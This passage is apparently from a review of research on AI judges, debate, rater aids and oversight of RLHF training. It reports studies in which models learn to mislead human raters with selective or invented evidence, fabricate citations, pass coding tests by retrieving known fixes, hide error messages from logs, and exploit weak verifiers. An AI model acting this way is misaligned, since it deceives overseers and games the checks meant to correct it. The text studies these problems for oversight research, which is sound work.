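Leniency within a conversation is different from *self-preference*, which is scoring one's own output above equally good output from another source. Self-preference is hard to identify because a strong model that scores its own answers highly may be right.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story ideas from the same list of 200. All ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other model rated Kimi's selections highly too. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's generosity, and left out two judges that gave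 almost everything the same score. The remaining preference for a model's own selections was 0.003 points, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.06.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reached a similar result by reanalysing published data from Laurito and colleagues. Five models had each described the same products, research papers and films, and the same five had then chosen between each model's description and one by a person. Żatuchin's measure was

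own-model premium = average share of choices for a model's own text − average share for the other models' texts

For products, the difference was 1.3 percentage points (78.8% − 77.5%). Across all three kinds of text it was 1.9 points, with a plausible range from −0.8 to 4.6. So there could be an effect of a few points, but a large one is unlikely. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Żatuchin declares a commercial interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

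All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose GPT-4's 36% of the time. Using a different company's model as the judge would not remove a bias that all the models share.

Żatuchin also summarises other recent work. Yang and colleagues tested 20 AI judges on pairs of answers of equal quality, and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. Guey and Bougault used a program to decide which answers were valid and found no self-preference in four model families, though they could not exclude effects below 13 points.

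St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* that models often identify whichever text they rate higher as their own. A study that finds models preferring text they identify as their own may therefore be measuring only which text they rate higher, rather than self-preference.

These results fit with those of Khullar and colleagues if models are lenient because they have just given the answer in the same conversation, not because they favour their own work. The evidence on labels is harder to reconcile. In a second experiment by Chae and colleagues, calling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its average score from about 4.5 to 4.9, regardless of its true source. Labels may matter more when a model rates story ideas than when it rates code, because story ideas have no correct answer.

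A model with no self-preference still has the blind spots described earlier, so it can be a poor check on itself.

### Checking with new evidence

The checking system in *VeriHarness*, from October 2026, shows how much better a model can find its own mistakes when it has new evidence. A model attempts a professional task ten times, such as writing a financial report from a folder of documents. One copy of the model looks for claims on which the attempts disagree and tries to settle each one from the source files. Another copy tries to refute the claims on which all ten agree. A third reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it.

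On one set of banking, legal and consulting tasks, 34% of the values that all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on were wrong, so agreement was not a reliable sign that an answer was right. Disagreement was more useful, because at least one attempt was right on 74% of the disputed claims, although the most common answer was right on only 47%.

Across five sets of tasks, a single attempt by Opus scored 49.6 out of 100 on average. Settling disagreements alone raised the average to 54.3, challenging agreed claims alone raised it to 52.6, and doing both raised it to 56.1. When the task was only to pick the best attempt, a checker with the same files and tools but without this procedure produced about half the gain. These are large improvements for a model checking itself. The study didn't test a checker from another company, so it doesn't show whether an independent one would have done better.

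In the set of tasks where the researchers checked, the copy that challenged agreed claims never rejected one that every attempt had right. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had checked a correct intermediate figure, and the mistake was in a later step. The researchers then let the system learn from graded failures on practice tasks. One of the rules it wrote for itself was not to count a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the earlier attempts. The electricity reports described earlier had the same problem, where a figure in the report matched the notebook and both were wrong.

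### Both sides in one explanation

A model can also write the case for and against its answer and leave the decision to the judge. Showing both sides helped on some wrong answers in Si's experiments and had little effect in Jain's. Palod and colleagues tested the idea on people who could follow the subject but couldn't easily check the answer.

The participants were high-school graduates, in five groups of 25. The questions were mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and lost 25 cents of a bonus for each misjudgment. DeepSeek R1 produced all the answers and the reasoning traces, the long working-out that comes before each answer. DeepSeek V3, a different model from the same company, wrote the explanations. The one-sided prompt asked it to explain why the answer was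 correct, and the two-sided prompt asked for reasons for and against.

| What people saw with the answer | Written by | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | DeepSeek V3 | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | DeepSeek V3 | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | GPT-4o-mini | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
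| Full reasoning trace | DeepSeek R1 | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

The table doesn't fully support the abstract's claim that only the two-sided explanation improved people's judgment. People who saw the full reasoning trace were as accurate as those who saw the two-sided explanation, at 60.4%, but accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers. The share of right answers accepted, divided by the share of wrong answers accepted, was 1.44 for the two-sided explanation, 1.39 for the trace and 1.11 for the answer alone.

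The differences are also small relative to the number of participants. Each group made about 200 judgments, so even if these were all independent, the 6.6-point gap between the two-sided explanation and no aid would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. The drop in accepted wrong answers, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is even less certain because it is based on about 100 judgments per group.

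The reasoning trace may have helped because it showed people signs that the reasoning was going badly, which a polished explanation removes. People said that 56.5% of the traces helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 83% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards. They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 35.6% of the others, and they judged the others more accurately (66.7% against 55.8%).

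A weakness of the two-sided format is that the model has to argue against right answers too. R1 correctly answered a question asking for the value of an integral. The case against its answer was that the method "might be misapplied", and that someone who got a sign wrong would arrive at a different option. Both points apply to almost any calculation, and neither identifies a mistake in this one. A judge who can't do the integral has to guess whether the criticism is a real objection or filler.

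The study compared one-sided and two-sided explanations from the same author. It did not include the same kinds of explanation written by a person or by a rival company's model, so it did not measure how much independence would have added.

### Debate and the single adviser

In a *debate*, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, and each can attack what the other has said. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. It also reports that, in earlier experiments with human advisers, judges often went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

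Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested both arrangements with questions about science-fiction stories. The advisers and debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each question had two answers, the right one and a tempting wrong one. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. In both arrangements the argument ran for three rounds and at most 900 words in total, and a program marked which quotes were in the story. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

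| Help for the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Human judges were no more accurate when they could ask the debaters questions between rounds. The judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy, which rose to 94% among the 65% of judgments made with at least 75% confidence.

The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive by generating many versions of each and having a model pick the most convincing. With two debaters, more persuasive arguments made model judges more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more than the other. With a single adviser, they made judges less accurate, because advisers arguing for wrong answers gained the most. When a debater misuses a quote, the opponent has the same story and a reason to quote the text that follows it.

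Human judges' 78% accuracy with a single adviser depends on the adviser being wrong half the time, so it is a poor guide to their accuracy with a model that is usually right. The judges were less accurate when the adviser was wrong. Since their accuracy with a correct adviser can't exceed 100%, they must have been right between 56% and 78% of the time when the adviser was wrong. If a model gave 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and these rates carried over, a judge with a single adviser would accept between 22 and 44 of the wrong answers. A judge with a debate would accept 12, but would also reject 108 right ones.

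*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared the two arrangements on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as the judges. Debate beat the single adviser again, but the researchers call the adviser a weak baseline for the same reason. A clear win over a judge who answered with no help and no article would have been strong evidence for debate, but they did not see one. In another version, the model chose which side to argue, which is closer to how an assistant defends its own answer. Judges were less likely to back a wrong choice when an opponent argued against it.

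Debate remedies one-sided selection if each side can show everything it finds, as in the earlier supplement example. Unlike a model writing a single explanation, each debater has a reason to look for what the other has left out.

A debate can't correct an error that both copies share. If neither copy's search returns the seven unfavourable trials, the opponent has nothing to quote, and the judge hears a strong case for the supplement and a weak one against it. This was very unlikely in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, because both debaters had the full story, which contained the answer, and a program checked their quotes. The researchers warn that without verified quotes a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and that stronger models may rely on knowledge that they can't cite and that no tool can easily check. Every human judge in the main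 comparison saw debates between copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether an opponent from another company would have found better arguments.

Someone also has to supply the two answers for a debate. In the experiment, one was always right because the question writers already knew the answer. An assistant that proposed both answers itself could offer two wrong ones. In *VeriHarness*, 26% of the claims on which the ten attempts disagreed had no correct answer in any attempt, so in a debate between any two of those answers, the judge would have picked a wrong one.

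## What happens when aided judgments are used for training

When a rater's verdict goes into the training signal, a misleading aid can teach the answering model what to produce next time. The worry is that the model becomes better at convincing raters without becoming more accurate. The argument has three premises:

1. Raters lean on aids when they judge answers.
2. An aid made by the answering model tends to support its answer even when the answer is wrong.
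3. Training makes the model produce more of whatever raters approve of.

If all three hold, training can reward a wrong answer because its aid is convincing.

### Objections to the premises

The first premise isn't true of every aid. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw only searches and quotes did no worse than unaided raters when the assistant was wrong, so a developer might avoid the problem by leaving out the assistant's verdict. But careful design doesn't always work. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 raters answer questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. One aid listed up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, without showing which one the model favoured. The other came from Gemini, which split the question into parts and suggested answers for the parts where its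 confidence was high. Three raters voted on each question.

On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the vote was right 36.7% of the time without an aid and 20.6% with the candidate answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it was right 36.2% of the time without an aid and 21.8% with the split question. The aids helped on questions the models got right, so overall accuracy changed little (62.5% without an aid, 61.7% and 64.5% with one). Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 of the 3,957 questions. Unaided raters corrected about 500 of those errors, and aided raters about 280. A developer would most want to keep these corrections, because they could teach the model something it doesn't know. The researchers warn that their comparisons are observational and don't establish that the aids caused the drop.

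The second premise doesn't need to be true of most aids. If a model defends its mistakes convincingly only some of the time, training can select those attempts and make them more common. One could still object that models often recognise their own bad work. Khullar and colleagues found that a model rating its code in a new conversation almost always scored a broken fix below a working one. But starting a new conversation doesn't help much with a false belief that the model holds in every conversation.

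One objection to the third premise is that right answers are easier to support, so rewarding approval mostly rewards the truth. This is often correct. If raters approve right answers more often than wrong ones, rewarding approved answers makes the model more accurate, at least at first. The exceptions are questions that the model never answers correctly, and cases where training has made wrong answers as convincing as right ones.

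### Random errors and errors that follow the model

Raters make plenty of mistakes without any aid, but most of these do limited damage because they cancel out across many raters. If raters comparing a right answer with a wrong one each pick the wrong one 20% of the time through tiredness or haste, a majority of 101 comparisons is almost certain to favour the right answer. But if the wrong answer comes with a misleading quote that convinces 60% of raters, a majority of 101 comparisons will favour the wrong answer about 98% of the time, and adding raters makes the error look like a firm finding.

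*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the general result for the formula that reward models use to predict raters' choices. If raters see everything relevant and make only the random errors the formula assumes, enough comparisons reveal the true gap in score between any two outcomes, even if more than a quarter of the individual choices favor the lower-scoring one.

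Random error does weaken the training signal, though. If raters flip a coin on 40% of comparisons, a 95% preference for the better answer shrinks to 77%, and the reward model learns a lead of 1.2 points instead of about three. The better answer still scores higher, but the developer needs more data.

Developers tend to spread comparisons over many questions and let the reward model find the pattern. Scattered rating mistakes give it no pattern to learn, but if raters regularly approve wrong answers that come with two confident quotes, it can learn to give two confident quotes a high score. Self-produced aids are likely to cause regular mistakes like this, because the same model produces the wrong answers and the support for them.

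### Choosing the best of 16 attempts

Return to the assistant that wrongly believes a supplement shortens colds. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer on every attempt but attaches a different pair of quotes each time, and one pair in five would convince a rater. The developer generates 16 attempts and keeps the one with the highest score from a reward model that predicts raters perfectly. The chance that at least one attempt would convince a rater is

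1 − 0.8¹⁶ = 0.97

The wrong answer is approved 20% of the time with one attempt, 59% with the best of four and 97% with the best of 16, though the assistant's knowledge hasn't changed. Reinforcement learning applies similar pressure gradually, by making high-scoring kinds of attempt more common.

The 97% figure depends on the 16 attempts being independent and on every question having misleading quotes to find. If half the questions had none, and 40% of the pairs were convincing for the other half, a single attempt would still succeed 20% of the time on average, but the best of 16 would succeed only 50% of the time.

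It also matters that the assistant is always wrong. Suppose half of its attempts give the right answer, and raters approve 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Then choosing among the approved attempts raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. Selection by approval is most dangerous when every attempt makes the same mistake, and *VeriHarness* showed that such shared mistakes can be common.

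Selection also makes approval less informative. Without selection, the rater is four times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one (0.8 / 0.2). If the developer takes the best of 16 attempts for every answer, the rater approves almost all right answers and 97% of the consistently wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.03. A user who later sees the chosen quotes is in the same position as the rater.

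The result depends on what the developer rewards:

| Arrangement | What training rewards | Chance that the chosen aid convinces a rater of the wrong answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and aid rewarded together | The rater's verdict on both | 97% | Better quotes can stand in for a better answer |
| Aid rewarded separately, for approval | The answer for being correct, the aid for convincing raters | 97% | The answer no longer gains from the quotes, but users still see them |
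| Aid rewarded separately, for correct verdicts | The answer for being correct, the aid for leading raters to the right verdict | Almost 0% | Someone must know the right answer |
| Frozen aid | The answer only | 20% | The model can learn which answers the aid favours |

A *frozen aid* comes from a system that developers do not update with the judgments it informs. In this example, it could be a retriever that searches using only the question. All 16 attempts would then be judged with the same passages, so extra attempts wouldn't give the assistant more chances to find misleading support.

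The assistant can still change its answer to suit a frozen aid. If it could give five different wrong answers, and the passages had an independent 20% chance of seeming to support each one, at least one would convince a rater 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). A frozen aid therefore gives more protection on yes-or-no questions than on open ones. The aid also has to be independent of the assistant from the start, which a frozen copy of the assistant would not be.

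Rewarding a model only for its answers doesn't automatically improve the aids it continues to produce, as Khan and Bhuyan found with search agents' citations.

### WebGPT and its references

WebGPT used the first arrangement in the table, since its reward model scored each answer and its references together. Nakano and colleagues had good reasons for this design, because raters find it much easier to judge whether sources support a claim than whether the claim is true, and they agree with each other more often about support.

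The researchers evaluated a system that generated several attempts and kept the one the reward model ranked highest, instead of using reinforcement learning. The smallest model made four attempts, the middle one 16 and the largest 64. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single attempts 68% of the time, but preferred the reinforcement learning answers only 58% of the time. The researchers suggest several explanations for the smaller gain, including that reinforcement learning exploited flaws in the reward model more easily.

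They noted that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question, and they saw this as an early sign of the cherry-picking they had warned about. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

WebGPT also supports the other side of the argument, because all three versions were more truthful than the corresponding GPT-3 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. The largest version gave true answers 75% of the time. The researchers credit WebGPT's preference for reliable sources, which came partly from Bing's filtering and partly from the researchers' instructions. They didn't directly test whether WebGPT invented fewer facts on ordinary questions, because raters had trouble spotting subtle inventions. They also didn't train a version with references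 from an independent source, so they didn't measure the effect of the cherry-picking they warned about.

### Do models learn to mislead raters?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after training of this kind. People's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. Their approval of the outputs rose, but the outputs were barely more accurate. When the trained models argued for wrong answers, they picked out misleading passages or invented evidence. The original models also invented evidence, but less convincingly. Models trained on correct answers instead of approval misled people far less often.

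In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and questioned what these results show. In the question-answering experiments, the model had to answer a question about a story and argue for its answer. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the story. The answering model received only the story's opening, which the critics estimate was too little to settle 86% to 88% of the questions. The answering model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could reward little except persuasion.

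The critics then repaired one of the three experiments. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer answering model and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original. When they ran the new set-up with the cut stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. This suggests that the original pattern depended partly on the older model or its prompt.

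The original study's first author defended not showing judges the story, noting that judges in an earlier debate experiment had not seen it either. But those judges had other help, including a program that marked genuine quotes. The critics did not rerun the tests with people, the programming experiment, or the question-answering experiment that produced the rise to 58.5%.

The critique therefore doesn't overturn the measured error rates, but it limits what they show. In the question-answering experiments, the reward model's only aid was one produced by the answering model. The repaired version gave both models the full story, which the answering model had not written, and training then made the answering model more accurate. Because both models got the story at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better judging and how much from better answering. The critics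 agree that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. They doubt that the original study shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training with raters.

The effect may also appear in citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations increased fabrication by 47.8 points more in the post-trained models than in the original ones. Asking for a longer answer without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the rise.

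Naboulsi also trained a scorer on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A rater who counted references without opening them would make the same mistake.

But this doesn't prove that the reward caused the fabrication. A model that has learned to follow instructions may supply citations on request even if it knows none. Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, and found no such pattern. An AI judge with web access decided which citations were fake, and when its searches worked poorly it tended to count real works as fabricated, so some of the rates are probably too high. To test whether the reward was the cause, researchers would have to change it during training and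 compare the results.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A self-produced aid can mislead a rater without containing anything false, because the rater sees only part of the evidence. Lang and colleagues worked out what training learns in this situation. In their model, the rater uses the visible part to form a belief about what happened, then scores an outcome by its expected value under that belief. If the visible part depends only on what happened, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will learn this expected value rather than the outcome's true value.

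A rater who treats the two supplement quotes as a random draw puts the chance that the supplement works at 84%. If another attempt correctly says it doesn't work and quotes one favourable and one unfavourable trial, the quotes cancel out and the rater gives that answer a 50% chance of being right. The rater therefore prefers the wrong answer, and adding raters who reason the same way only makes that preference clearer.

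Lang and colleagues define two ways in which training can go wrong. They measure the rater's overestimate as

overestimate = max(0, value as it appears to the rater − true value)

and the underestimate in the same way with the two values swapped. *Deceptive inflation* means that, compared with the truly best behaviour, the model's behaviour looks better to the rater and produces larger overestimates on average. *Overjustification* means that the behaviour reduces the rater's underestimates but is worse overall. They prove that if training on partial views favours behaviour that isn't the best, and the best behaviour isn't among its favourites, the result must show at least one of these faults. The same problems arise with direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model.

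In their examples, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads a log. The agent can run a command in a way that hides error messages. If the rater tends to assume a clean log means nothing went wrong, training rewards hiding the errors. If the rater is instead too suspicious of short logs, training rewards long logs that the rater doesn't want to read. For an assistant that answers questions, the equivalents would be leaving out the seven unfavourable trials and burying a simple correct answer under twenty citations.

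Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. In small simulations where the researchers knew exactly what the simulated rater believed, accounting for the rater's partial view led to the best behaviour in three of four cases where standard training had failed. In the fourth, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had used the command that hides errors, so no calculation could recover separate values for the two outcomes from the ratings. Developers don't know real raters' beliefs this precisely, but the researchers prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in what the model learns, provided the ratings contain enough information.

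### Training for answers that a weaker judge can check

Another approach is to train the model to produce answers whose mistakes are easy to find. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied grade-school mathematics, where the written solution is itself an aid for checking the final answer. They first trained a model only to get the answers right. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew strange and hard to follow. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. Training only on correctness therefore avoids rewarding persuasion but can make the work harder for people to check.

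Their alternative alternates between training a large model and training a small judge model, called a verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model plays two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the training data, train a fresh verifier on them and repeat.

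Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool. People also judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly, even though the model had trained against a small AI judge. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct, but they were correct less often than those of the model trained only on correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

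Verifiers with about a thousandth of the large model's computing power worked well, but much smaller ones made training unstable. When the verifier was as large as the model it judged, it didn't become more robust, and the solutions were hard for people to follow. The researchers suspect that a model can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a judge very similar to itself, which would be another reason to doubt a model's copy as a judge. They say that poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result.

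They also tried rewarding the model only for the verifier's approval. In each round, they kept the verifier fixed and trained the model until fewer than 20% of its answers were right. So keeping the verifier fixed doesn't prevent exploitation when its approval is the whole reward. After the verifier was retrained on the successful tricks, the model generally took longer to find an exploit in the next round. In later rounds, it failed to find one against some of the larger verifiers before training ended. But in a pilot study with design flaws, people became no better at judging the solutions over these rounds.

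Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, used separate models to produce the answer and the aid. They first trained a solver for correctness and froze it, then trained a second model to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The rewriter had to keep the solver's answer, and it was penalized for a convincing rewrite when that answer was wrong.

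Accuracy was 57.0% for the solver and 56.9% after rewriting, compared with 22.3% for a model that learned to answer and persuade together. The joint model did not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. Kim and Lee showed that separating the two tasks preserves accuracy, but they did not test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

Both methods need problems with known answers. Grade-school mathematics has many of these, but a developer who already had a reliable answer to every question about supplements would need raters much less.

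A low average error rate is also not enough for a judge whose approval becomes a reward, because training pushes the model toward the cases the judge gets wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes a limit on false acceptance that holds for every strategy from an average over a set of tasks. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the kind of limit that repeated questioning can provide. If a false claim survives each round of questions with probability at most q, it survives T rounds with probability at most qᵀ. With q at one half and five rounds, that is about 3%. But if the model made 16 independent attempts and kept the best, the chance that at least one survived could be as high as 40%. The paper also warns that a fixed AI judge does not automatically meet the conditions for such a limit. It reports strong results in chemistry and physics, where the judge knew enough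 to keep asking useful questions.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) aims for judges that check reasoning step by step, with guarantees that hold even while the answering model is being trained or is trying to fool them.

### Safeguards and their costs

In their own documents from 2025 and 2026, laboratories describe help for raters as necessary but unfinished. At Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues kept the AI checker's verdict on sentences where its confidence was high and sent the rest to human raters, who saw the checker's searches and quotes but not its verdict. Together, the raters' majority votes and the checker's own verdicts were right on 91.3% of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone and 89.3% for the same arrangement with unaided raters.

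The researchers recruited raters for 375 hours of paid work to cover 611 sentences, or about 37 minutes per sentence across all its raters. This method leaves the checker's confident mistakes in the training signal, because no person sees them. When the raters later improved with practice, the quotes stopped helping, so a developer would need to keep testing whether an aid still helps.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper on coding agents, argues that no fixed reward can remain effective as a model improves. Under its criteria, a check must be practical to run at scale, reflect what people want and withstand a model that is learning to exploit it. Automated tests are practical at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only part of what people want. AI judges are also practical at scale and can assess more, but a model can exploit them as it improves. Expert review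 reflects what people want and is hard to exploit, but it is too slow and expensive for routine training.

The team found that agents sometimes passed the tests by retrieving the original fix. These attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so a reward for passing would have encouraged them. After the team filtered out poorly specified tasks and monitored how the agents worked, the share of tasks solved by such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The equivalent for a question-answering model would be to inspect its searches as well as its quotes. Monitoring would catch an assistant that opened the seven unfavourable trials and left them out of its answer, but not one whose searches never returned them.

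Having experts check a sample is a compromise between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. Wen and colleagues note that careful judgments from several experts with no time limits are too expensive for large-scale training. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgments made with full information and many cheap ones made without it.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 aided verdicts and experts need six minutes to check each one, about the pace of the experts who checked AI-written health conclusions. Checking them all would take 1,000 hours, while checking a random 500 would take 50. If one answer in ten is wrong, the sample will contain about 50 wrong answers, which the developer could give to other raters to judge without the aid. If the aided raters had accepted 35 of them and the unaided raters accepted 20, the developer would have good reason to stop training on the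 aided verdicts. The sample is large enough to reveal a harmful aid, but much too small to replace the other 9,500 verdicts.

*DeepFact* shows that experts make mistakes too. Their errors will do less harm to the audit if they look for evidence themselves, starting from the question rather than the model's quotes. If they work from the same two favourable trials as the raters, they are likely to approve the same wrong answer about the supplement.
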